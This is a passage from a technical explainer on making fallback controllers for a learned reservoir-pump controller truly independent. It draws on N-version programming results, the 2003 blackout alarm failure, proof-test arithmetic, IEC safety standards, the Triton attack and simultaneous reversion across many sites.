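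The reply comes from one side of the dispute, but the NASA result makes it hard to blame careless students. It is less certain how far the finding extends, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that it might not hold for other programs. In a later paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described fault correlation as a matter of debate. Lyu had been among the critics.

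The same data also show that diversity helps. On average, a single version failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a group of three, in which at least two had to be right, failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. An operator can therefore use several diverse models to reduce errors, but multiplying their failure probabilities would overstate the benefit.

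Learned models may be even less independent than the students' programs, because a mistake in shared training data can affect networks of any design. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made writing programs much cheaper and people have started to generate many versions from one specification. Versions from the same language model probably share many mistakes, so the low price of each version is a poor guide to how much reliability it adds.

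With only two versions, a disagreement also doesn't show which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. Trains can wait at a red signal, but a nearly empty reservoir has no equivalent safe state.

### The alarm failure of August 2003

A backup can also fail because it takes over the fault along with the work. This happened at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada. The official inquiry's report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, gives this sequence:

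| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm program stalls soon afterwards |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and its programs move automatically to the backup server |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | The first of three major power lines trips after touching a tree |
| 15:08 | Technicians finish restarting the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
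| 15:42 | The control room tells the technicians that the alarms aren't working |
| About 16:06 | The cascade of power failures begins |

According to The Register (2004), a coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at once. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an infinite loop, and unprocessed events piled up until the server failed. The backup server received the alarm program in its stalled state and failed after 13 minutes, though it would have been useful if the main server's hardware had broken.

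FirstEnergy's operators didn't know they had lost their alarms, so they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. Other utilities telephoned about tripped lines, but the operators dismissed at least one of these reports because their own system showed nothing. The technicians were misled too, because after the restart the diagnostics showed every expected process running. A heartbeat might have been equally misleading. A better check would be to send a test alarm every few minutes and confirm that it appears on the operator's screen.

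The inquiry found that the alarm failure, overgrown trees and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system all contributed to the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the causes to decisions by people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation.

A learned controller can pass a fault to its fallback in much the same way. The tracking described earlier lets the idle baseline, a PI controller, follow the model's commands. If a bug makes the model output "not a number", the value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero, a baseline tracking that output will have its integral term become "not a number" too, as will every command it calculates afterwards. The baseline should track the pump's measured flow, discard any value outside 0 to 400 m³/h, and be able to restart without data from the model.

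### Faults in an idle fallback

While the baseline ran the pump every day, a broken cable or a wrong setting would have shown up quickly. Once it only waits in reserve, such a fault can remain hidden until the fallback is needed. If hidden faults occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year and engineers test every $T$ years, a fault lasts half a test interval on average. The fallback is then unavailable for a fraction of the time of about

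$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

Engineers call a test for hidden faults a proof test. With 0.1 hidden faults a year, the fallback is unavailable on average $0.1 \times 1 / 2 = 5\%$ of the time if tested yearly, and 0.4% if tested monthly. Suppose the reservoir needs its fallback once a year to avoid running dry, and a failure of the fallback costs €200,000. Testing monthly instead of yearly then cuts the expected loss from €10,000 to about €830 a year, while the eleven extra tests cost €1,100 at €100 each.

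A second fallback helps less than one might hope. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's formula for two channels of which only one has to work. Without repair times and faults that the equipment detects by itself, it simplifies to

$$U_2 \approx \frac{\bigl((1-\beta)\lambda T\bigr)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

With $\beta = 5\%$ and yearly testing, the two fallbacks are unavailable together 0.55% of the time, and shared faults cause slightly less than half of that. With monthly testing, the figure falls to 0.023%, and shared faults cause about nine tenths of it. Their share rises because more frequent testing reduces joint downtime from independent faults far more than joint downtime from shared faults.

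These figures assume that the test finds every fault. Suppose engineers check only whether the baseline sends the right command and never start the pump. If that test misses a fifth of the faults, and these are found only at an overhaul every ten years, the fallback is unavailable about 10% of the time despite monthly testing. A proper test feeds the decision module a low reading, lets the baseline start the pump and measures how long the water takes to arrive.

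Maintenance can also disable a backup. The regional grid coordinator MISO had a program that normally analysed the grid every five minutes. On the day of the blackout, an analyst switched off its automatic trigger to fix a problem and forgot to switch it on again. Nobody noticed until about 14:40, by which time FirstEnergy's alarms had failed for an unrelated reason. Every proof test should therefore end with a check, preferably by a second person, that the fallback is active again.

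### Running the plant where the fallback doesn't work

A fallback with no faults can still fail if the model has taken the plant to conditions for which nobody tuned the baseline. Imagine a cooling loop in which the baseline controls the outlet temperature with a valve. Once a minute it moves the valve by 5 percentage points per degree of error. If each point changes the temperature by $g$ degrees, and the temperature settles within the minute, the error changes from $e_k$ to

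$$e_{k+1} = (1 - 5g)\,e_k$$

Engineers tuned the baseline with the valve about half open, where $g = 0.12$ and each step removes 60% of the error. The learned controller saves pumping energy by using colder water and a nearly closed valve, where $g = 0.48$. The factor in brackets is now −1.4, so if the baseline takes over, an error of 0.5 degrees becomes −0.7, then 0.98, then −1.37, and the swings grow until the valve reaches the ends of its travel.

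The recoverable region should exclude such states, but an engineer who calculated it with the old value of $g$ would have included them. The safest remedy is to test the baseline at the new operating point before letting the model operate there. If the baseline fails the test, engineers can retune it or narrow the model's operating envelope.

The plant may also change to suit the model. A waterworks whose model pumps mostly at night might sign a cheaper electricity contract that limits its daytime power. The baseline could then not run the pump at full rate during the morning peak, when the reservoir is most likely to need it. Operators who have lost their manual skills could do little to help.

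### Safety standards and the Triton attack

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industry. Both cover safety functions like the reservoir's float switch, which cuts the pump's power when the water is too high. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* quotes IEC 61508's definition of a common-cause failure, which covers concurrent failures of two or more separate channels that lead to system failure.

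IEC 61508 permits safety functions and ordinary functions in one system. All of the system's hardware and software then count as safety-related, unless the designer can show that a failure of the ordinary functions can't cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. If a waterworks ran the float switch's logic on the model's computer without showing this, the neural network would also have to meet the standard.

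IEC 61511 requires enough separation to stop the ordinary control system from compromising the safety system. It also allows operators to claim a risk reduction of no more than a factor of ten for protection provided by ordinary control. A baseline inside the ordinary control system therefore cannot replace the float switch, however well it performs in tests. Norwegian petroleum rules similarly require "sufficient independence" between safety barriers. Hauge and colleagues explain that this means operators must take measures against simultaneous failure.

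ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, adds guidance for learned components but no binding requirements. It classifies these components by their role in a safety function and by how well existing safety standards can cover the technology. Where the standards don't fully cover it, the report discusses further measures, including supervision by a conventional non-AI function. This is close to the Simplex arrangement, and the supervisor has to be independent for the same reasons a fallback does.

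Failure rates don't account for an attacker, who can deliberately look for a part that the model and its fallback share. In 2017, attackers installed malware now known as Triton on the Triconex safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers run each calculation on three processors and take a majority vote, which protects against the failure of one processor. But all three run the same program, so malicious code can reach them together. The attackers used an engineering computer that could reprogram the controllers. A key switch that should have prevented the reprogramming was in the wrong position. The attack was discovered after some controllers detected an error and shut the process down.

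An engineer's laptop at the reservoir may be able to change the model, the baseline and the switching level, so an attacker who takes it over could disable all three. CISA and its partners list bypassed safety measures among the cyber risks of AI in operational technology. A float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply, with no network connection, would still prevent an overflow. It would not stop the reservoir from running empty, so the low-level trigger needs similar protection, such as a physical switch that blocks changes to the baseline.

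### Many sites reverting at once

A fallback that works at one site may fail when every site uses it at the same time. Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller utilities often buy products with AI already built in and rely on third-party services. One faulty release or cloud outage could therefore disable models at many utilities at once.

Ten reservoirs like the one in this example might share one treatment plant that can deliver 2,500 m³/h. This is normally ample, because total demand averages 1,500 m³/h and the models spread the pumping over the night. If all ten models fail in the morning with the reservoirs low, each baseline commands 400 m³/h. The plant can supply only 250 to each reservoir, less than the peak demand of 300, so the levels keep falling by 10 cm an hour. The engineers verified each fallback separately, assuming full flow. A joint failure requires higher switching levels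 and a rule for sharing the water.

The electricity grid is a shared part too. Suppose 2,000 sites use one vendor's model to delay pumping until electricity is cheap, and the vendor's service fails during the evening peak. If all the levels are below 2.5 m, 2,000 pumps of 100 kW start almost together and add 200 MW of load. Before other generators respond, the grid's frequency changes at a rate of

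$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ the added load, $S$ the capacity of the connected generators, and $H$ the energy in their rotating parts, expressed in seconds of full output. For a 50 Hz grid with $S = 10{,}000$ MW and $H = 4$ s, the frequency falls by 0.125 Hz per second. Without any response, it would be down by 0.2 Hz after 1.6 seconds. A large grid would hardly notice the same load, but a small or weakened one might.

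Each site can wait a random time before starting its pump. If the starts are spread over half an hour, the 200 MW load would rise by less than 7 MW a minute, which generators can follow much more easily. At peak demand a reservoir can lose up to 30 cm of water during the delay, so a pump can wait if its reservoir is at 2.2 m but has to start at once if the level is 1.2 m. The sites also need to return to their models at staggered times, because 2,000 pumps stopping together would disturb the grid in the other direction.

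### What separation costs

Suppose a second level sensor costs the waterworks €2,000, a separate controller for the baseline €3,000, and a battery with direct wiring €1,500. Over ten years this comes to €650 a year, and monthly proof tests add €1,200. The total of €1,850 a year is more than half of the €3,150 that the model saves. Separation also adds equipment that can break and settings to keep consistent. Large plants can spread these costs over a larger saving, but for a single small reservoir they may determine whether a learned controller is worth having.

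No amount of spending can remove every dependency the two controllers share. Both act on the same water, serve the same town and depend on engineers' understanding of the plant. They also share the pump, unless the waterworks buys a second one. A €60,000 diesel pump would cost €6,000 a year over ten years, almost twice the model's saving. But the shared pump was already a risk before the model was installed, so the model increases that risk only if it wears the pump out faster or keeps the reservoir lower than the rule did.

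The arrangement needs the decision module, but the module is a new part that both controllers share. If it has a 0.001 probability of failing to switch after the model fails, this adds only 0.00001 to the probability of losing both controllers. But the module can also cut a working controller off from the pump. If the probability of that is 0.001 over the same period, it is more likely than a joint failure of the two controllers, which has a probability of 0.00059. The waterworks can reduce this risk with a relay that connects the pump to the baseline whenever the decision module loses power or stops sending a signal. The relay can also stick, so it belongs in the monthly test.
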